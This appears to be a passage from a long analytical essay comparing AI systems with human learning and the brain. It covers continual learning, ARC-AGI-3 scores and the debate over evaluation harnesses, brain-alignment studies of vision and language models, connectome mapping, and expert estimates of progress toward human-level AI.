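Continual learning means learning new things during use without losing old ones. It is difficult for neural networks because the same weights are used for many skills. Training a finished model on new material alone can damage what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually avoid this by mixing old material with the new and by training in large rounds, months apart. The model's weights don't change between rounds.

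The essay uses StarCraft to explain why this matters. AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league, but its win rate there stopped rising. Some top players suspected that, with only about 200 Grandmasters in each region, the same people kept playing the program and worked out how to beat it. The essay calls this an anecdote, but the reasoning is sound. A program with fixed weights has the advantage in a best-of-five match played in one sitting, but a person would probably have the advantage over a hundred games spread across a month.

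Developers have several substitutes for continual learning. The simplest is learning within the prompt, which is fast but ends with the conversation. A system can also keep what it learns for longer by saving notes to a file and retrieving the relevant ones the next day. This works well for facts, such as a client's address or the cause of last week's software fault. It works less well for skills that are hard to put into words, much as people don't learn to ride a bicycle by reading a manual.

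Test-time training comes closer to what a brain does, because it changes the weights. Before answering, the system trains briefly on the few examples that come with a new problem. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the ARC Prize Foundation's first test, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. Test-time training helped raise the score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5% in the foundation's 2024 competition. A team from the chip company Nvidia won the 2025 competition with a small model and the same technique, scoring 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. But systems like these typically discard the changes after each puzzle, so they don't build on what they learn.

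Wiblin could find "literally no progress" in continual learning, or learning that lasts, behind the sudden improvement in AI agents at the end of 2025. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, and programmers began trusting them with whole projects after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin attributes the improvement to more data and computing power, which made each step less likely to go wrong. A system that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right will do so about 90% of the time. A model can therefore become much more useful without continual learning, at least when someone can write down in advance everything it needs to know.

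### Learning from the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. He often compares how much data children and models take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so if the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 115 terabytes through the eyes. A large language model is trained on roughly the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

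By LeCun's count, children get plenty of data and only their supply of words is small, which complicates the argument about sample efficiency. But children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so the large quantity of visual data can't be essential. Much of this data is also repetitive, since one moment usually looks almost the same as the next.

Text is easier to learn from than video. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited, but a video has too many possible next frames to do the same. LeCun proposes predicting a simplified description of what comes next rather than every pixel. A system that does this well has a world model, which means it can estimate the effects of an action before taking it.

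Meta's researchers tested the idea in 2025 by training a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robots. It could then guide a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. The Effective Altruism Forum essay therefore goes too far when it treats learning from video as technologically impossible at present. But a million hours is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old can do far more than move objects on a table. LeCun is still pursuing the idea. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build world models.

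### Energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which comes to 3.5 megawatt-hours over the first twenty years of life. Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, or about 370 times as much. Developers rarely publish figures for newer models, which are much larger. But a developer can run any number of copies of a model after training it once, while every person has to grow up separately. GPT-3's training therefore took very little energy per user when spread over millions of users.

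The cost of running AI is harder to justify. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* offers an unusually direct comparison, because people and an AI played the same kind of puzzle games. A human tester attempted about nine games in 90 minutes. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy the tester's brain used would cost 0.067 cents a game. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for a set of 55 games, or about $342 each. That price also covers chips, staff and profit, but even if electricity made up only a hundredth of it, Astra would have used about 5,000 times as much energy as a brain. The gap is smaller when wages are included. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted and $5 for each game completed, so the AI was roughly 20 times as expensive.

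Energy would prevent AGI only if a capable enough system needed more than anyone could supply. The essay argues that it would, citing a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord. He found that scaling up the reinforcement learning of LLMs (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) by the same factor again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can keep growing as it has, but it doesn't rule out progress from better methods or show how much training AGI would need. A machine that used a thousand times as much energy as a person could still have a person's abilities, though few employers would pay that much to run it.

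### What Marcus, Sutton and Karpathy think

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 1998 that neural networks fail on inputs too different from their training data. In an October 2025 lecture, which the magazine R&D World reported the following spring, he complained that AI companies had spent a quarter of a century promising to fix this with a little more data. He was also one of the three critics who replied to the Nature commentary on AGI in 2026.

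Marcus would like to combine neural networks with other kinds of system, including the symbolic programs that dominated early AI. There is some evidence that this helps. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a symbolic program with no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that explains a puzzle's examples, and it solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about $0.000035 each. Combined with the Nvidia team's network, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. These results are impressive for the money, but an LLM, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026.

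Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to LLMs mainly because they learn from what people have written, while animals learn from the consequences of their own actions and never stop learning. R&D World quotes a message in which he praises Marcus for arguing so persistently that LLMs are limited, and presents it as a reversal. In his famous 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power win in the end, but he didn't endorse LLMs in particular, so he has changed his position less than the magazine suggests. He also wrote the message before the better agents of late 2025 appeared, so it doesn't show whether they impressed him.

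In October 2025, according to Wiblin, Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected that making them work would take another decade. Two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and compared the effect of the new agents on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. He had changed his mind about how useful agents are for programming, but he didn't claim that they now learn as people do. He has also remarked that models which solve complex mathematics problems still struggle with "some very dumb problems". His change of mind is a reason not to expect little from AI in the near future just because it lacks some part of human intelligence.

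### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

All these sceptics predict that AI will do badly in situations it hasn't met before. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test this. François Chollet, who created the series, and his colleagues define AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. They built 135 small video games with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner.

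The later levels of each game combine rules from the earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions a player needs on each level, compared with people who were also playing for the first time:

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

Here $a_l$ is the number of actions the AI took on level $l$, and $h_l$ is roughly the median for the people who completed that level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as they did gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A level that it doesn't complete counts as zero, and beating the human figure earns only a small bonus. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on:

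$$E = \frac{S_1 + 2S_2 + \dots + nS_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}$$

Suppose a game has five levels and an AI completes the first three, taking twice as many actions as people did. It scores $(1 + 2 + 3) \times 0.25 / 15$, which is 10%. If it had needed only as many actions as people did, it would have scored 40%.

The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, while the newsletter writer Alberto says in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but its estimate is more believable than Alberto's because $h_l$ leaves out everyone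 who gave up.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that when the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Foundation then changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median and recalculated the scores, which put Claude Opus 4.6 in the lead with 0.50%. Completing just the first level of a five-level game as efficiently as people do is worth 6.7%, so the models failed to get past the tutorial in most games.

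Scores then rose very quickly. The figures below come from the private games the Foundation uses to test commercial models. It runs every company's models with the same basic software.

| Model | Date (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
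| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The early models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of play. GPT-5.5 mistook one unfamiliar game for Breakout, an old arcade game about knocking down bricks. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. That success reinforced the theory, and the model applied it to level 2 and never recovered. Marcus would expect this kind of failure.

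Some of the trouble came from the test's harness, though, which is the program that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. OpenAI found that the Foundation's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a brief visible reply. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, enough for about forty pictures of the grid. So GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the record grows too long. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

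Whether this is cheating depends on what the extra software contains. The Foundation had found that a harness researchers wrote with some of the public games in mind raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. A score achieved with such a harness mostly reflects the ingenuity of its designers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses of this kind but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This seems fair, since people taking the test can remember what they were thinking a minute earlier.

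The Foundation therefore tested Astra in two ways. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's settings for retaining reasoning and for compaction, its best score rose to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

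The title of TNW's article is too strong, however. Astra's 62.7% is eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same games in the Standard harness, so the model itself had improved a great deal. The adapter lets the model keep what it has already worked out, but it doesn't contain solutions to the games. Comparing Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% without it is misleading, and TNW admits to having published that comparison itself.

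### How much this resembles human learning

In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games. These results complicate the essay's 2025 claim that AI's data efficiency was improving far too slowly to match people's within ten years. AlphaStar needed thousands of times as much experience as a person to master StarCraft, but Astra, once trained, learned new games from less experience than people needed.

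Astra's memory in these games consisted of text and stored reasoning. It kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses suggests that good records, which leave the model's weights unchanged, can serve much of the purpose of memory within a single task. The Foundation sometimes uses "continual learning" to mean carrying a lesson from one level to the next. Astra can do this, but it is a much weaker requirement than keeping the lesson for life.

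The score also counts only actions, not thinking, so a model can consider thousands of possible moves without penalty before it makes one. It doesn't count anything that happened in training either, which would matter most if developers had trained their models on similar games. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the right names for ARC's colours when the prompt had given it only numbers.

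There is some evidence that ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a game with common rules but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. OpenAI also released Astra after the format was public, so a similar check on Astra would be valuable.

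Later work disagrees about what made the games hard. The Foundation meant to test reasoning, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. A person sees a picture, while the standard software gives the model a grid of numbers. If the paper is right, part of the early gap had little to do with learning. The Foundation's best evidence against this is that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with the same grids and a better strategy. Outside researchers can't easily settle this because they don't have the private games. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent that writes programs to model each game, had to use the 25 public ones. Those are easier, and the Foundation doesn't accept scores on them as evidence of progress towards AGI.

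The Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it said before any model did well that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and most take a person only a few minutes. They also don't test whether learning builds up from one game to the next. Someone who played all 55 private games would probably get better at new ones, but Astra's weights stay the same throughout. To measure continual learning, testers would have to check whether the AI gets through the fiftieth game faster because it played the first forty-nine, and whether it can still play the first one a month later without working it out again.

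## Comparing the inner workings of AI and the brain

GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person needs, but its score doesn't show whether it learns similarly to a brain. To find out, researchers have to compare their internal activity. They usually measure brain alignment, which is how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. This is separate from alignment with human values. Outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of a commercial model like Astra, so nearly all the evidence comes from smaller models with public weights.

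### How to measure brain alignment

Researchers start by presenting the same stimuli, such as photographs or a recorded story, to a model and to a person or animal. In monkeys, they usually record brain activity with electrodes, which pick up single neurons or small groups. In people, they mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of activity. It divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, each containing a great many neurons.

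They then fit a regression that predicts the response of one neuron or voxel, $\hat{y}$, as a weighted sum of the outputs of the model's units, plus a constant. Fitting the regression's weights doesn't change the model.

Next, the researchers apply the formula to stimuli they left out of the fitting. They calculate the correlation $r$ between predicted and recorded responses, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

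The last step is to correct for noise. A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the highest possible correlation, $c$, from repeated recordings or from how well other people's brains predict this one. The score is then

$$\text{brain alignment} = \frac{r}{c}$$

Suppose a regression on a single unit gives $\hat{y} = 2x + 1$. For four new pictures the unit's outputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the predictions are 3, 5, 7 and 9 spikes. The neuron fires 5, 3, 9 and 7 times. Both sets average 6. For each picture, we multiply the prediction's difference from 6 by the recording's difference from 6, and the four products add up to 12. Perfect agreement would have given 20, so the correlation $r$ is 12/20, or 0.6. If noise limits any model to 0.8, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

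Researchers average these scores over many neurons or voxels. Some square the correlation first, which turns 0.75 into 56%, so figures from different studies are often not comparable.

### Larger vision models

The most careful evidence on whether AI becomes more brain-like as it grows comes from vision. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 image-recognition networks from scratch, so they could vary network size and the number of training pictures separately. They compared the networks with recordings from monkeys in four areas of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas primates use to recognise objects. It runs from V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where they respond to whole objects. They also measured behavioural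 alignment, which is high when a network mixes up the same objects as primates do.

Two curves summarise the results:

$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06} \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

$C$ is training compute, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. As $C$ grows, the behavioural score approaches 1, while the neural score never passes 0.48, about half the highest score possible given the noise. Increasing compute from $10^{18}$ to $10^{21}$ operations raises the behavioural score from 0.30 to 0.54 but the neural score only from 0.39 to 0.45.

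On this curve, halving the remaining shortfall from perfect behaviour takes about 100,000 times as much compute. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

The neural plateau hardly depended on the kind of network. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, scored fairly well before any training. Vision transformers started much lower and needed far more pictures, but with enough data all the networks reached about the same level. Training without labels didn't raise the plateau. The gains from scale were largest in IT and smallest in V1.

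An earlier study, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), tested 135 networks against recordings from the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of two monkeys. For years, networks that recognised objects better had also predicted IT activity better. Among newer networks, the most accurate at recognising objects tended to predict it worse.

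The recordings also showed which part of a picture each neuron responded to. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany a face, whereas the best-matching units in a highly accurate network often responded to the background. Using the background can be a good way to label photographs, since water is a strong hint that the object is a boat.

Linsley and colleagues removed much of the mismatch by training six networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked as important in an online game. These networks predicted IT activity significantly better than the best of the ordinary networks, so the mismatch seems to come more from the training than from the design.

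Whether alignment levels off or falls probably depends on which networks and pictures researchers choose. The controlled study deserves more weight, because Linsley and colleagues used ready-made networks that differed in many ways at once and only 14 pictures per monkey. Larger networks trained in the usual way did not become much better models of the brain in either study.

### Language models

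Language models seem to stop getting better at predicting brain activity at a modest size. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories from a radio programme. They gave the transcripts to three families of models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), and used whichever layer of each model best predicted the brain activity. In all three families, the models with 3 billion parameters predicted it about as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. In the Qwen family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models had practically identical average scores, both 0.07 higher than that of the 1.5-billion model.

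Earlier studies had found that alignment rises with model size, and the smallest models' poor results fit that pattern. But the experiment gave larger models little chance to do better, because each model received only about the previous 20 words. The scores therefore couldn't reflect an ability to follow a long story. The correction for noise can also turn weak predictions into high scores. Oota and colleagues kept every voxel with a ceiling of at least 0.05, and at that minimum a correlation of only 0.04 counts as 0.8.

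They then compressed the models, either by storing the weights less precisely or by deleting the smallest ones. This made the models worse at handling grammar and the links between sentences, but most compression methods left brain alignment almost unchanged.

Ordinary stories may hide such differences, because a model can predict a good deal of brain activity just from which words appear. iXBT's *Мозг различает смысл предложений лучше языковых моделей* (2026) describes an Australian experiment that kept the words nearly constant. The researchers wrote 108 English sentences, including pairs such as one where an operator brings equipment to a director and another where a director brings an operator to the equipment. Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner. The researchers compared brain and model by checking whether sentences that produced similar brain activity also had similar representations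 inside the model, rather than by fitting a regression.

For sentence pairs with nearly the same words, transformers did not match the brain's language areas, with a correlation of about −0.05. A model that explicitly recorded who did what to whom reached about 0.07, which is still close to zero, so even the better model captured very little. When GPT-4 received the sentences directly, it judged their similarity better than its internal representations had suggested, so it may have had the right information in a form that this comparison couldn't detect.

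### Predicting the model from the brain

A regression can pick from thousands of model units and ignore the ones that don't help. For example, a model could have 100 units, of which ten behave exactly like a monkey's neurons and 90 do something no brain does. The ten would be enough to predict every neuron, so the model would get a perfect score.

Reverse prediction detects this by fitting the regression in the other direction, from neurons to model units. In the imaginary case, the neurons would predict only ten of the 100 units. Kohitij Kar's group at York University in Toronto developed the test. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) reports that the group published the results in Nature Machine Intelligence. The group used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other altered versions of the same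 objects. The models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' units poorly.

The imbalance may arise because the researchers recorded too few neurons to predict anything well. But Kar says in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* that it disappears when they compare one brain with another. This makes the explanation less likely, though a model's units could still be more varied than a second monkey's neurons and therefore harder to predict. Kar also says that the units that match the brain are better at predicting human behaviour, so the part that models and brains share seems to matter.

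The imbalance isn't a fixed property of neural networks. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, added a penalty during training that concentrated a vision network's activity in fewer independent patterns. The share of the variation in the network's units that monkey neurons could predict rose from 12% to 29%. To weigh this against any loss in the usual direction, they combined forward prediction $F$ and reverse prediction $R$ in a single score:

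$$B = \frac{2FR}{F + R}$$

This harmonic mean rose from about 20% to 31%. However, these rounded figures imply that forward prediction fell from roughly 60% to 33%, a bigger loss than the "modest reductions" that Kostousov and colleagues describe. Activity with fewer independent patterns is also easier to predict from anything, so the rise may be due as much to the network becoming simpler as to it becoming more brain-like.

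Changing the stimuli can also expose a hidden difference. Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, recorded from the IT of two monkeys watching 300-millisecond videos. Networks trained on video predicted the later part of the neurons' response somewhat better than networks trained on still pictures. The researchers then trained a program to read the direction of an object's movement from the neurons or from a network, and tested it on videos in which moving random dots replaced the object's shape and texture. The program could still read the direction from the monkeys' neurons, but it did no better than chance with any of the networks, so the networks had tracked the changing appearance of objects rather than their motion. Judged on natural videos alone, the networks trained on video would have seemed closer to the brain's way of seeing.

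### Whether the brain-like parts do the work

Even a real match between a brain and part of a model doesn't show that the model uses that part to solve the task. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) tested this by removing parts of 17 LLMs. Each layer of an LLM runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and researchers can switch them off one at a time.

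The task was to continue patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. People saw the patterns as icons while the researchers tracked their eyes and recorded electrical activity from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The models received the patterns as words or symbols. The researchers counted an attention head as brain-like if its outputs were similar for patterns that produced similar EEG responses and different for patterns that produced different responses. To find the heads that solved the task, they copied a head's output from a run on an intact prompt into a run on a scrambled one and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

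The heads' rankings by contribution to the answer and by similarity to the brain were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 of 5,120 heads that contributed most to the answer cut accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the most brain-like heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing heads at random. Across the 17 models, removing the task-solving heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal did. For the brain-like heads, this difference peaked at 12.8 points, and only after about twice as many heads had been removed.

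Many of the brain-like heads gave most weight to the odd one out, such as the lone B, which is also where people tended to look. Removing 800 heads of this kind from Llama-3.1-70B left its accuracy at 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads usually left it below 50%. This suggests that a model that gives weight to the same item as people do may still solve the puzzle differently.

The brain data in this study are limited, though. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, and the EEG responses are group averages. Noise could hide some of the relationship between similarity to the brain and usefulness.

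Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about language. They retrained BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama, all small models, so that the models still predicted text as well as before but became bad at predicting fMRI recordings of people reading. For comparison, they trained the same models the same way with the brain images shuffled, which left no real link between text and brain activity for the training to remove. On more than 200 language tests, the models that lost their brain alignment did worse, especially on grammar and meaning, while models trained to be more brain-like improved.

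The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance on one set of recordings and was inconsistent on the other, where the training had reduced alignment less.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for competence in language, but their experiment supports only a weaker claim. A brain's response to a story contains information about the story's grammar and meaning, so training a model to predict that response badly may erase that information from the model. Any system needs that information to use language, even if it is very unlike a brain. The comparison with shuffled images doesn't rule out this erasure, because shuffled images give the training no such information to erase.

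The two studies can both be right, because they used different tasks and removing a few heads differs from retraining a whole model. Together they suggest that models and brains hold much of the same information about what they read, but that we can infer little from this overlap about how a model gets from that information to an answer.

### The debate over brain foundation models

Neuroscientists disagree about how much they can learn from models that predict brain activity. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or started work on foundation models of the brain in 2026, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. These models are large networks trained on recordings from many people or animals. In November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in The Journal of Neuroscience whether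 such models will help explain brain activity, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

The optimists have some impressive results. Meta's TRIBE v2, trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, predicts brain responses to films, speech and text. On one set of high-quality scans, its predictions correlated with the group's average response twice as strongly as the typical individual's scan did, according to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*. Another model, trained on about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, can predict responses in mice that weren't in its training data, The Transmitter reports.

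The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* gives a reason to expect this to work. Groups of neurons follow collective patterns that are similar across individuals, so a model can learn them from pooled recordings. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, Takuya Ito of IBM Research compares large AI models to a new imaging technology. Researchers could try thousands of experiments on a model and run only the most promising ones on people.

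Sceptics reply that a good prediction isn't an explanation. Ancient astronomers predicted the movements of the planets quite well with circles that don't exist. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, says of AI, "You can’t explain one black box with another black box" (The Brown Daily Herald, *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, 2026).

Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, agrees that nobody built these systems to explain the brain, but proposes altering and observing them as biologists do with fruit flies. Her experiment with Merlin is an example, since no one could retrain a person to have a less typical brain. This seems a good answer to Pavlick as long as researchers check what they find against real brains.

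The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that models of the brain need feedback from the world, the mechanics of limbs and a modular organisation like an animal's. For example, the springiness of a leg helps produce walking, so someone who studied only the brain could wrongly credit it with the leg's contribution. TRIBE v2 performs well without a body, but it was trained on scans of people lying still, when the body matters less.

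Progress with these models doesn't show that AI in general is becoming more like a brain. The Decoder reports that TRIBE v2's accuracy keeps rising with more brain recordings, whereas Gokce and Schrimpf found their plateau in networks that had learned only from pictures. Engineers can improve a model's predictions of brain activity by training it on brain recordings, but larger models trained only to do other tasks have not become much more brain-like.

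### Copying the brain's structure

Other researchers try to copy the brain's parts directly, sometimes in hardware. An ordinary computer keeps its memory and processor apart and spends much of its time moving data between them. Shankar and colleagues survey neuromorphic chips, which put the two together and work only when one unit sends a pulse to another. This could save a great deal of energy. Some of these chips use memristors, components whose electrical resistance changes with the current that has flowed through them, so the resistance can serve as a weight.

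Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, about 16 times as many neurons as a mouse has. But its neurons are much simpler than a mouse's, and nobody knows how to connect them the way a mouse's brain does, so it isn't 16 times as capable. Shankar and colleagues also list practical problems, including components that vary from one to the next and a lack of good software.

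Copying a particular brain would require a connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. To make one, researchers usually cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every fibre from slice to slice. They have completed connectomes only for very small nervous systems.

| Animal | Neurons | Detailed wiring map |
|---|---|---|
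| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system (1986) |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole adult brain (2024) |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025) |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex (2024) |

In 2025 another team mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which together contain about 166,000 neurons. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains more than 500 million synapses and is about a five-hundredth of the animal's brain. The human sample is about a millionth of a human brain.

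A complete map of a mouse brain may be feasible. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that the map would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion. The article now estimates that five years and $100 million would be enough. Researchers can swell the tissue to twenty times its size, so cheaper light microscopes can image it, and label neurons in different colours to make them easier to follow.

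Most of the saving has to come from automating error correction, which made up at least 95% of the original estimate. Google's PATHFINDER software can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, one cubic millimetre would take about 15,000 hours, so a whole brain would need a lot of parallel work. The author also expects that some of today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. That prediction is much more speculative, because a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's and mapping it is only the first step.

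Simulations of the fly's brain show how useful a wiring map can be. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues simulated the brain from its wiring, using the same simple equation for every neuron. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons help start feeding. Another team built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system. The map didn't show how strongly or quickly each type of cell responds, so they estimated those values by training the network to detect motion. The network's activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

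Larger simulations rely more on guesswork. In 2025, researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's entire cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. No complete wiring map exists, so they built the simulation from general data on cell types and the links between regions. It therefore represents a typical mouse cortex and includes nothing that a particular mouse has learned.

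Even a complete map of a brain's connections leaves out a lot. It comes from dead tissue, so it shows the connections at one moment, not how they change as the animal learns. The size of a synapse gives only a rough idea of its strength. The map also misses most of the chemical signals that spread between cells without passing through a synapse, including many neuromodulators.

In 2023 a team at Princeton led by Andrew Leifer stimulated the roundworm's neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. Biologists had had a map of the worm's wiring for 37 years, but it often failed to predict which neurons would respond and how strongly, partly because chemicals released outside the synapses carried some of the signals. Biologists can now simulate a worm that wriggles towards food, but they still can't reproduce everything a real one does with its 302 neurons.

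## Estimating how fast the gap is closing

Most of the comparisons so far show how far AI is from the human mind or brain at one moment. Premise 3 of the argument from slow progress is that the pace won't change much, and anyone who uses it to predict a date first has to know the pace. Some people estimate the pace by asking researchers how much of the distance their field has covered. Others score successive AI models on the same scale and see how quickly the scores rise.

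### Asking people with twenty years in a field

Robin Hanson, who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, guessed that his part of the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years. At a conference in 2012 he asked a few others who had been in the field for twenty years, and they roughly agreed. He kept asking experts he met at talks and workshops until 2017. Their answers are fractional progress estimates, meaning guesses at what share of the distance to human level a field has covered.

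If a field covers a share $f$ of the distance in $T$ years and keeps the same pace, the time it still needs is

$$\text{years left} = \frac{T}{f} - T$$

If the first 5% of the distance took twenty years, the whole distance would take 20/0.05 = 400 years at the same rate, leaving 380. The table applies this calculation to the answers Hanson published.

| Field | Who answered, and when | Covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace | Change of pace |
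|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 | None |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 | None |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Not given |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 | Not given |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
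| Early visual processing | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | 380 | Slower |
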